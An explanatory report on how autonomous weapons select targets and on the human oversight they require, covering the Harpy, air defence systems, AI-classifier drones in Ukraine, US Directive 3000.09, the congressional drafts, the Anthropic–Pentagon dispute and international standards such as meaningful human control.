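# Human judgement and oversight of autonomous weapons, and whether operators can understand them

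## How an autonomous weapon picks a target and where people can intervene

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once switched on, can select and attack targets with no further action by an operator. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence. Navies have for decades had guns and missiles that can fire on incoming missiles without a person triggering each shot, and by the early 1990s Israel had a drone that hunted radars unaided. The newer development is that a small drone can carry a camera, a computer chip and a program trained to pick out vehicles or people. Both sides in the war in Ukraine have reportedly sent out such drones with nobody choosing the individual target.

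Governments have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). By August 2026 the talks had produced no binding rules, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Defence policies such as that of the United States require commanders and operators to exercise judgement over the use of force. Supporters of this requirement argue that it keeps someone accountable, adds context that a sensor lacks and guards against hacking. Critics reply that an operator cannot judge what a system will do if its workings are opaque. Both positions depend on what a person can decide, see or stop during an attack.

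### One attack from start to finish

Military staff call the chain of actions that ends in a strike the "detect-to-engage" sequence, or kill chain (CNAS, 2021). The Harpy, made by Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), is a good example to follow through this sequence. It is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until its sensor finds a target and then dives into the target.

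The attack begins with a commander, who sets the objective and chooses the weapon without any machine taking part. The commander wants to put enemy air defences out of action, perhaps to open a corridor for aircraft, and decides that a Harpy is suitable.

Next the crew defines the target type and the area. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) describes two settings, a loitering area and the radio frequencies for the weapon to search for. These settings are the whole description of the target. The crew doesn't have to name a particular radar, and IAI advertises that a crew can launch the Harpy without knowing where its target is. People therefore have to exercise a great deal of judgement at this stage. They can ask who else might be transmitting on those frequencies, how close the area is to a town, and how long the intelligence will stay accurate,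 given that the munition can fly for nine hours.

Launch is the last moment when the crew can simply decide against the attack. IAI sells the Harpy as a "fire and forget" weapon. But Watts and Bode also record work on a datalink for designating targets remotely, so operators may be able to intervene after launching some versions.

The Harpy then begins its search by flying itself to the area and circling. Detection occurs when its seeker picks up a transmission, which shows only that something stands out from the background. The Harpy then classifies that something by comparing the signal with the stored frequencies. Engineers and crew wrote that rule, and anyone with access to the settings can read it. If the signal matches, the Harpy engages the target without asking an operator to confirm.

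If the radar shuts down, the Harpy abandons its dive and goes back to circling. The enemy's radar crew, not the people who launched the weapon, trigger this by switching the radar off.

Damage assessment comes last. The Harpy destroys itself in the attack, so people have to learn the result another way, such as from another aircraft or from the radar's continued silence. All of this describes the design, and Watts and Bode, who worked from brochures, press reports and other open sources, caution that they cannot tell which automated features armed forces have actually used.

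### Air defence in automatic mode

On a ship under missile attack, the same steps take seconds. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) lists the Phalanx gun, the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot among weapons that can, under defined conditions, select and engage targets without a person firing each shot. According to *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015), people decide beforehand which features make an incoming object a threat. Radar tracks approaching objects, and the system fires at those that meet the criteria, because a person approving every shot would be too slow. Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had such a system or were developing one.

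The operator here decides when to turn on the automatic mode and under what criteria, then watches the engagements as they happen and can halt the system. Scharre and Horowitz concede that halting it may come too late to prevent a wrong engagement and may only prevent the next one. In mitigation, they note that the crew sits beside the equipment and can override it at the hardware level, and that the systems fire at objects (missiles, rockets and aircraft) rather than people. But aircraft usually carry people, which weakens the second point.

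A Harpy crew has hours to think before launch but no role afterwards. An air defence crew can see what is happening throughout but has very little time to act.

### A drone with an image classifier

In February 2025 Russia began using the V2U, a loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence described as autonomous. It can reportedly use onboard AI to perceive, select and attack targets where jamming has cut off radio control, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. People still choose where to send such a drone and what it should look for. It differs from the Harpy in how it classifies targets. A radar seeker can check a frequency against a list, but a camera produces a picture, and no engineer can list everything a truck might look like from every angle, in any light, half hidden under a tree.

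Engineers get round this with a trained classifier, usually a neural network. The computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers that record the brightness and colour of each point. The network multiplies these numbers by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums, and repeats this through many layers. The last layer produces one raw number for each category the designers included. In a common design, a final formula turns the raw numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw number and divides each result by the sum of the results.

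Suppose a picture produces raw numbers of 3 for tank, 2 for truck and 1 for empty ground. The formula turns these into 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which total 30.2. Dividing each by the total gives scores of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The label is "tank", which has the highest score. The weapon attacks only if that score reaches a threshold that people set separately. At a threshold of 0.6 the drone dives, and at 0.8 it keeps searching. A lower threshold makes the weapon miss fewer targets but attack more of the wrong things.

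The weights come from training. People gather many pictures and label each one. The network starts with random weights and gets most of the labels wrong. A training program measures the error, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. People choose the pictures, the categories, the measure of error and the layout of the network, but the program sets the individual weights. The rule that separates a tank from a truck consists only of those weights, perhaps millions of them, and an engineer who printed them would find no line about tracks or turrets. In that sense nobody wrote the rule, which is why people dispute whether operators can foresee what such a weapon will do.

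The score only compares the categories on the designers' list, so it is not by itself the probability that the label is right. If the camera passes over a tractor, the three scores still add up to 1, and the model has to label the tractor as a tank, a truck or empty ground. The label "truck" also doesn't show whether soldiers or farmers are driving it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously*, adds that models learn what a category of target looks like without being trained on the actual object that the drone will meet. He cites a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 after its operators set it to attack fuel tanks.

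An operator with a working radio link can make up for some of this by looking at the picture and approving the strike or calling it off. Stop Killer Robots' *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022) notes that many loitering munitions reportedly require such approval, because it is uncertain when and where they will strike and civilians may be in the area. Without the link, people can influence the strike only through the choices they make before launch.

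### Three categories, and the "loop"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sorts weapons by who selects the target:

- An **autonomous weapon system** can select and engage targets after activation without further intervention by an operator.
- An **operator-supervised autonomous weapon system** is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
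- A **semi-autonomous weapon system** engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group. A model of tank is not.

A weapon can be autonomous without being complex. Scharre and Horowitz treat a machine's complexity and its relationship to a human controller as separate matters, and the Harpy, for example, picks targets with a simple frequency check. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the American definition is broad enough to cover purely mechanical devices, including landmines, although the directive itself exempts mines from its rules.

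Most public discussion uses older terms. A human is "in the loop" if the machine must wait for a person's approval before each attack, "on the loop" if a person watches and can stop it, and "out of the loop" if a person can neither approve nor stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches these terms to semi-autonomous, supervised and autonomous weapons. By these definitions, a human is out of the loop with the Harpy, on the loop with a Patriot battery in automatic mode, and in the loop with a drone that needs approval to strike.

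The match is rough, partly because the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous, so "autonomous" cannot simply mean "out of the loop". Homing missiles are also hard to classify. A guest on ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* describes a pilot who decides that an enemy radar is a legitimate target and fires a missile at it. Some distance out, the missile turns on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it. Nobody supervises it after launch, even if the radar turns out to be on a school. The guest classes this missile as semi-autonomous, which would put a human "in the loop" although nobody can call it back. But Lundgren and Wood count anti-radiation missiles, which home on radars in this way, as autonomous weapons.

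Such a missile differs from a Harpy mainly in how long and how widely it can search. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* compares the Harpy with the HARM, an American missile of this type. A person directs the HARM at a target, and its short flight leaves it little time to find anything else. Scharre and Horowitz say that crews launch homing munitions in general so that only the chosen target should be in view when the seeker turns on. The category therefore depends partly on how a crew uses the missile, and a crew that fired the same missile in the hope of finding a radar would be using it much as others use a Harpy.

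The same is true, more plainly, of drones that can run in either mode. Anduril, an American defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", meaning that the drone can carry out the whole mission while a person supervises. But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, the company's chief executive said that the operator must make the final decision once the drone has found a potential target. The Altius is semi-autonomous when used that way, but under different orders it would be an operator-supervised autonomous weapon, and nobody could tell which it was by inspecting only the airframe. IAI openly lets customers choose whether to operate its Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy with both a camera and a radar seeker, with a "man in the loop" or fully autonomously.

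Even when a weapon's orders are fixed, its category can be unclear. Just Security describes a hypothetical brigade that sends a swarm of drones to attack a particular tank formation, which reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. An operator selected the formation, but that formation no longer exists, and the directive doesn't make clear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one.

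### Planners and software that only recommends

A classifier identifies what is in the picture, while a planner is a different kind of program that chooses what to do. The planner starts from a goal and a set of possible actions, estimates where each action would lead, and picks the one with the best expected result. In a drone, it might choose between circling for a second look and diving at once, or divide targets among a swarm. Some weapons need no planner because they follow a fixed instruction, such as attacking anything that scores above the threshold. The distinction matters to an operator because a classifier fails by getting a label wrong, whereas a planner can choose an action the operator never wanted even when every label is correct.

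A decision-support system may contain both kinds of program, but it does not fire. It finds possible targets, ranks them or drafts a plan, and a person then has to give the order. According to Small Wars Journal, AI may help to detect, identify and prioritise targets in current American practice, but a human makes the final decision to engage. The directive does not cover autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, so such software appears to fall outside it. The distinction between decision-support and weapon systems may not last long. Scale AI, an American company, promotes "agentic warfare", in which AI agents propose courses of action to commanders and also carry out plans of several steps. According to Just Security, it is unclear where such agents would fall in the Pentagon's categories.

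### The test near Bakhmut

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, shows that people can still choose the targets when much of an attack is automated. According to Just Security, the drones could adjust their flight after losing the radio signal and use onboard vision to identify and prioritise targets, but operators still selected the final target groups on their screens.

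In an earlier Ukrainian test, people reportedly did not make that selection. *New Scientist* published the story in June 2026 from an interview with Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and *Ars Technica* covered it the same month as a one-time test. Small Wars Journal dates the test to around mid-2024 and places it near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut. A crew launched ten drones towards a chosen area in what the developers called "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications, searched with onboard AI and attacked what they found. "There is no connection to the drone at all, you cannot see the video," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers*. Operators later flew piloted drones over the area and put the losses at "a couple of soldiers, one truck". People chose the objective, the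 area and the moment of launch, but they could not see or stop anything between the launch and the damage assessment.

The only public evidence for all this is the account of Kokhanovskyy, a drone maker. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed it, and officially the country fields no weapons that select and engage targets without human involvement. The later flight could show dead soldiers and a wrecked truck, but not what label or score had led each drone to attack, or whether the drones would have told a soldier from a civilian. Kokhanovskyy's remark that "everything it sees will be killed" suggests that sparing civilians depended mostly on choosing an area with only enemy troops in it. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes of the deaths as fact, whereas Small Wars Journal writes "if confirmed", which better suits a single uncorroborated source.

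It is also uncertain whether this was the first such attack. A 2021 United Nations report described the possible use of autonomous weapons in Libya's civil war, including the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that attacked convoys and retreating fighters without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says a human operator carries out its strike missions.

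## What United States policy requires of human judgement

American forces may develop and use autonomous weapons, but they must follow the Department of Defense's policy, Directive 3000.09. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. No reliable report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the January 2023 text is probably still in force.

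The Department could have finished an update to the directive without announcing it. A 2023 law requires the Secretary to notify the congressional defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). But the public might not hear of such a notice.

NSPM-11 contains few instructions about the directive's new text. Trump asked for "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, and for a yearly review of the directive, which had never had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The memorandum doesn't mention human judgement over the use of force, but it requires the AI that national security agencies adopt to be "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective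 action. A strict reading would rule out a drone that cuts its communications after launch. But the memorandum is mainly about adopting AI faster, and the Department may read "controllable" more loosely.

Some Democrats in Congress suspect that the update will weaken the rules. Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth in June that the update would increase the risk of harm to civilians, Small Wars Journal (2026) reported. Michael Horowitz, co-author of the 2015 introduction to autonomous weapons, worked on the last revision as a Pentagon official and is less worried. He trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

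### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that engineers design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "operator", "failure" and "target selection", but not this phrase.

The United States explained the phrase in a white paper submitted to the CCW talks in Geneva in August 2018. The paper describes "appropriate" as a flexible term because no single level of human judgement suits every situation. The right level can vary with the weapon, the domain (land, sea or air), the kind of war and the circumstances of the operation, and even between functions of the same weapon. For example, a ship's crew might leave the tracking of incoming missiles entirely to a computer but decide for themselves whether to switch on automatic fire.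 The United States considers it most important that the machine carries out the intentions of its commander and operator, and regards manual control as only one way to achieve that.

People can therefore exercise their judgement well before an attack. Designers do so when they choose the target categories, commanders when they authorise the weapon for a mission, and crews when they decide to launch. The Congressional Research Service describes the requirement as human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why" to employ the weapon. Somebody must weigh the conditions in the area and choose to send the weapon, which may then act on its own.

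A judgement made before launch is useful only if the weapon stays within the conditions the person had in mind. The directive therefore requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and an area that match the intentions of the commander and operator. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator. Suppose a commander concludes that only enemy vehicles will use a valley road before dusk. That conclusion doesn't cover the next valley or the same road after dusk, so a drone still searching at dusk must stop or get operator input.

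Anyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The armed services must also certify that operators have had the training they need to exercise judgement.

The standard allows some unintended attacks. The directive requires developers to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". The definition expressly excludes lowering the risk as far as possible by never engaging targets. The directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, and assigns the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering to oversee work on minimum thresholds.

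### Why the policy does not require a human in the loop

Many people believe American policy requires a human in the loop, and the Department has encouraged that belief. One of its officials told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The directive does not require a person to approve every attack. The Congressional Research Service states that the requirement for human judgement does not mean that a weapon operates with a human in the loop. This also follows from the directive's procedure for approving autonomous weapons. If a person had to approve every attack, no weapon could both count as autonomous and pass the procedure.

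The official may have meant only that a person always decides to use the weapon. In that sense a Harpy has a human in the loop, and so does a landmine, because a person laid it. The phrase then doesn't distinguish weapons that wait for approval from weapons that don't. The official may also have been describing current practice, in which people reportedly still make the final decision to engage. The Department could change that practice without violating its policy.

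In a reported Ukrainian test near Bakhmut, ten drones cut their communications and attacked whatever they found in a chosen area. The American directive doesn't forbid such an attack merely because nobody approves the individual targets. A commander could argue that they exercised the necessary judgement when they chose the area and the moment of launch. But the drones would have to pass the Department's highest level of review, and the reviewers would have grounds to object. The directive includes the principle that the Department must be able to disengage or deactivate AI systems that show unintended behaviour. Nobody could do that by radio after the drones had cut their links, so the drones would have to detect the problem and stop by themselves.

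### The senior review

An autonomous weapon generally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Formal development begins once engineers have a preliminary design and have reduced the main technical risks. Fielding means making the weapon available for real operations rather than tests or exercises.

The first step is to decide whether the weapon needs this review at all. The Department of Defense exempts four groups:

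- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against attacks that are very fast or come in overwhelming numbers
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

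The exemptions for defensive weapons apply only if the weapon selects equipment, not people, as targets. They appear to cover the Phalanx gun and the Patriot battery in automatic mode. They would not cover a Harpy, which searches for radars and attacks them without human supervision. A drone like the Altius, which can work with or without an operator's final decision, would need the review if the Department intended to use its autonomous mode. Officials must explain in writing why a weapon is exempt, and commanders need specific approval to use it later in a way the exemption doesn't cover.

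If the weapon is not exempt, the military service or agency developing it submits it to the Under Secretary for Policy. The two reviews differ in who signs and in what they must verify:

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
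| Human judgement | The design has the capabilities that people need to exercise it | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow people to exercise it |
| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and security measures are in place, with monitoring for changes in the environment, data or use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests have assessed the weapon under those conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly |
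| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

Before development, the officials must also verify that the design keeps engagements within the intended time and area, and that the design and the plan for using it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before fielding, they check that operators and commanders have training that explains what the weapon can and cannot do. A working group from offices across the Department supports the reviewers. All its members must be federal employees or serving members of the armed forces.

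If the officials refuse, the Department may not develop or field the weapon. Their approval covers the weapon as they reviewed it. The weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that they fall outside the original approval. This rule could be hard to apply to a weapon with a trained classifier, because engineers might retrain the classifier every few weeks on new pictures, and the Department wants them to be able to make such changes quickly. Each change might be small, but the weapon could behave very differently after twenty of them. The directive does not specify how much change is substantial.

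The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". Any of the officials who conduct the reviews may request a waiver. The directive doesn't define urgency, limit how long a waiver lasts or require anyone to announce it. But the waiver clause covers only the review and doesn't mention the central standard on human judgement, the testing requirements or the duty to conduct a legal review, which appear elsewhere in the directive.

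Outsiders cannot easily tell how demanding the process is in practice. In March 2019, more than six years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). The exemptions may have covered everything the Department wanted to field, or the prospect of a review may have discouraged developers from proposing anything more autonomous. Congress now requires the Secretary to report to its defence committees every year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so the committees should have a better idea than the public does.

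### From the 2012 version to the 2023 version

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defence, issued the first directive in November 2012, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) recounts. It already required appropriate levels of human judgement. According to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the Department left the core unchanged when it revised the directive in January 2023, and attributed the revision to new technology, a changed security environment and its own reorganisation.

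The 2012 text defined an autonomous weapon as one that could act without further intervention by "a human operator", as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists. The 2023 text has only "an operator", but this change matters less than it might seem because the new glossary defines an operator as a person.

Other changes in the 2023 version had more effect. It created the working group and added the exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It also replaced some of the officials who sign. The Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff took the Chairman's place as a reviewer. In 2012 a single under secretary covered both technology and acquisition, but the Department later split that post in two, so the reviewers now change between the two stages.

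The largest addition in the 2023 text concerns AI. The directive now incorporates the Department's ethical principles for AI, which the Secretary of Defense adopted in 2020. These require people to remain responsible for AI and to have an appropriate understanding of it. The directive also requires developers to test that any AI in a weapon is robust. It doesn't cover AI outside weapon systems, such as software that recommends targets to a person, so NOTUS is only partly right in reporting that it doesn't cover AI.

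### Criticism of the standard, and the case for flexibility

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, has criticised both versions of the directive. It objected to the first version's waiver and to its scope, which covered the Department of Defense but not agencies such as the CIA. Those objections still apply, because the 2023 version keeps both the waiver and the limited scope. After the 2023 version came out, the group maintained that the policy was no substitute for a treaty. It has long argued for meaningful human control, a stricter standard than the directive's.

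Others object that the word "appropriate" is vague. One interviewee told Small Wars Journal that "ambiguity serves the interest of those deploying these systems." An officer accused of using a weapon with too little judgement could reply that the level was appropriate in the circumstances, and the directive contains no definition that an investigator could use to contradict this. The standard campaigners prefer, "meaningful", is also open to interpretation.

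The United States argues for flexibility on the grounds that any fixed level of human judgement would be wrong for some weapons. A rule strict enough for a drone searching a town would prevent a ship's crew from defending itself against a volley of missiles. Technology also changes quickly. Horowitz told NOTUS that the Department drafted the current version to be adaptable, and Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said that a new policy on AI can be out of date within six months.

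These are good reasons not to demand approval of every shot, but weaker reasons to set no minimum requirement. The Department could, for example, require anyone launching a weapon that searches for its own targets on land to have recent information about the area, and still leave ships free to defend themselves.

Increased funding also puts pressure on the standard. For fiscal year 2027, the Department requested $55 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields large numbers of drones, compared with $225 million the year before. Senator Joni Ernst, the Republican chair of a Senate armed services subcommittee, told a hearing in May 2026 that the Department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous weapons at a speed that the directive "was not designed to contemplate" (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion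 Bet on Future War*).

### The Senate committee's draft

The Department can revise the directive on its own authority, as long as it tells Congress afterwards, but a law would be harder to change. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill that would write much of the directive into law and add to it. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the text mostly follows a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority accepted. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* that the draft also includes much of a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly meant to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force.

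The draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds practical requirements. Human operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and intervene in or stop what it is doing. The weapon would need a fail-safe that allows manual control and would have to give its controllers adequate data to monitor it.

This appears to go further than the directive, which treats operator-supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon. Taken literally, a duty to allow supervision and termination would be hard to meet with a fire-and-forget weapon like the Harpy, or with a drone that flies on after jamming cuts its radio link. But the committee largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons and urges the Department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its draft would also permit a new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to a summary by the Senate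 Armed Services Committee. The Department might therefore argue that it meets the duty if an operator can supervise a drone until the link fails.

The Department would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind each weapon's selection of targets. Such records could have settled some of the questions about the Ukrainian test, such as which label or score led each drone to attack. They would reveal less about why a neural network produced that score, because the rest of the "logic" would be a very long list of weights.

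A separate repository would collect system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are likely to be more common than accidents and can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. The draft would also write the senior review into law and make the Pentagon's operational testing office responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected. According to Liang, the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The draft would ban the use of autonomy and AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

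NOTUS points out that the draft still doesn't describe what human judgement would look like. The draft's rules cover what a weapon and its records must provide, but not what an operator should consider or how much time they should have. A person who watched a screen without questioning anything on it might satisfy the rules.

The House Armed Services Committee approved a shorter version on 5 June. It would leave more of the detail to the Pentagon but extend the directive to cover mission planning. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called the extension a "big change".

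The war in Iran shows why some lawmakers want rules for planning and targeting software as well as for weapons. Early in the war, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility. The strike drew attention to the military's use of AI models to identify likely targets, although the reported cause was outdated data rather than a model. A person approving a strike can miss such an error because they see the same wrong label.

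Neither committee's text was law by early December 2026. Congress was still considering the annual defence bill on 3 December, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls*, and it was unclear which provisions on human judgement the final version would include.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, tried to set a limit of its own as a supplier to the Department. In July 2025 the Department had awarded Anthropic and three other AI developers contracts of up to $200 million each. It used Claude for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, but was not publicly known to be using Claude, or any other leading AI model, inside an autonomous weapon.

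In the Congressional Research Service's account of the dispute, Anthropic reportedly asked how the Department was using Claude, and officials became concerned that the company might try to restrict some uses. The Department reportedly asked Anthropic and other AI companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes". Hegseth had ordered a similar policy on 9 January. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

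Anthropic's stated objection to fully autonomous weapons was reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but argued that today "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". This objection is to current technology, so it could lapse as models improve. In the meantime, Anthropic held that no level of human judgement before launch would be enough if Claude chose the targets.

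The Department's position was that such decisions belong to the government. The official who spoke to NOTUS said the human operator and the chain of command are responsible for using AI lawfully. Trump later added in NSPM-11 that forces need "full confidence" that their tools will be available when they matter most. A commander who plans an operation around a model would be in a difficult position if its maker could withdraw it halfway through.

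The Department and Anthropic may have agreed about the technology. The Department's own reviewers could refuse to approve a weapon run by Claude because it was unreliable, which was also Anthropic's reason for its restriction. But the Department can revise or partly waive the directive, and Congress has passed no law on the reliability of the AI models the Department uses. Permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes would therefore have let the Department decide how much human judgement was enough. Anthropic's restriction would have removed one of the Department's options, at least with Claude.

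Anthropic and the Department each had a reasonable claim to decide. A developer probably knows more than its customers about how its model fails. But nobody elected Anthropic, and it cannot see the intelligence or the military alternatives that a commander has to weigh. One company's restriction would also do little to limit autonomous weapons in general if the Department could buy a similar model from a competitor with fewer conditions.

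On 27 February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Department to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security and to bar defence contractors from working with it, and allowed up to six months to move away from its products. Anthropic challenged these measures on 9 March in a federal district court in California and in the federal court of appeals in Washington, D.C. The district court granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April the court of appeals denied Anthropic's request for a stay. The Congressional Research Service describes this denial as undoing the injunction. As of 21 April, neither court had finally decided whether the measures were lawful.

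NSPM-11 turned the Department's position into a general policy in June. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, prevent the use of or materially modify an AI system that American forces depend on, unless the government knows and approves. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law allows. Many observers took this as a response to the Anthropic case, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them.

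## What other governments and the United Nations talks require

Most governments that have stated a position agree with the United States that people must stay responsible for what autonomous weapons do. They disagree about how much a person has to know and do, and about whether those requirements should be legally binding. No treaty settles either question, so the existing standards are national policies, voluntary commitments and draft texts.

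### Britain, NATO and the Political Declaration

*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper from Britain's Ministry of Defence, opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". Depending on the situation, a person might supervise the weapon in real time or only set the limits within which it operates. Britain therefore doesn't require anyone to approve each attack. The crew of a Harpy could claim their involvement was appropriate because they chose the frequencies, the area and the moment of launch.

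The ministry's rulebook for AI, JSP 936, dates from November 2024 and is more practical. It covers all the ministry's AI, not only weapons. Each major part of the organisation must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks. One of the ministry's five principles requires that the relevant people appropriately understand an AI system and its outputs, and that engineers design the system with this in mind. The principle doesn't specify how much understanding is appropriate for someone launching a drone that uses a neural network.

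NATO's members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021 and kept them when they revised the alliance's AI strategy in 2024. The principles apply to defence AI in general and contain no special rule on selecting targets.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published a revised version that November. More than fifty states have endorsed it, though Russia and China did not join at the launch. It isn't legally binding, and much of it resembles American policy. Its endorsers agree, for example, that senior officials should oversee military AI with serious consequences, and that personnel should learn enough about a system's limits to avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite good evidence that it is wrong. The first version called for human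 control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version dropped this.

### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners and states prefer a stricter standard, "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase into the debate in 2013 while criticising British policy. The group started from the view, which it expected most people to share, that a machine applying force with no human control is unacceptable. It also expected most people to agree that a person who presses a "fire" button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't exercising control in any real sense.

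Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. They asked for technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent. Its user should have accurate information about the intended outcome, how the weapon works and where it will operate. People should be able to act or intervene in time, and someone should be accountable afterwards.

US Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which can be exercised entirely before launch if that suits the weapon. Meaningful human control ties the person more closely to each attack and its effects. A commander who approved a type of weapon months earlier wouldn't meet this standard unless somebody also knew enough about the particular area and the likely targets. Meaningful human control therefore includes understanding, and in a March 2026 statement to the Geneva talks, Stop Killer Robots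 (2026) called users' "functional understanding" of a system a key component of it. An operator who reliably knew what the weapon would do could have this understanding without being able to read a network's weights.

The United States rejects the phrase "meaningful human control", partly because governments interpret "control" so differently. In its 2018 white paper for the Geneva talks, it also argued that an operator could control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement, by reflexively approving whatever the machine recommended.

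The American example of the reflexive operator is nearly the same as Article 36's example of the "fire" button. Article 36 concluded that control must be meaningful, whereas the United States concluded that control was the wrong thing to ask for. The American argument works well against a rule that someone must approve every shot, but less well against Roff and Moyes, who proposed no such rule and asked for an informed user.

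### The Red Cross position

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed more specific rules. Since 2021 it has called for bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on autonomous weapons that target people. For all other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on the types of target, on the area, duration and scale of use, and on the situations in which forces use them. It also wants people to be able to supervise these weapons, intervene and switch them off in time.

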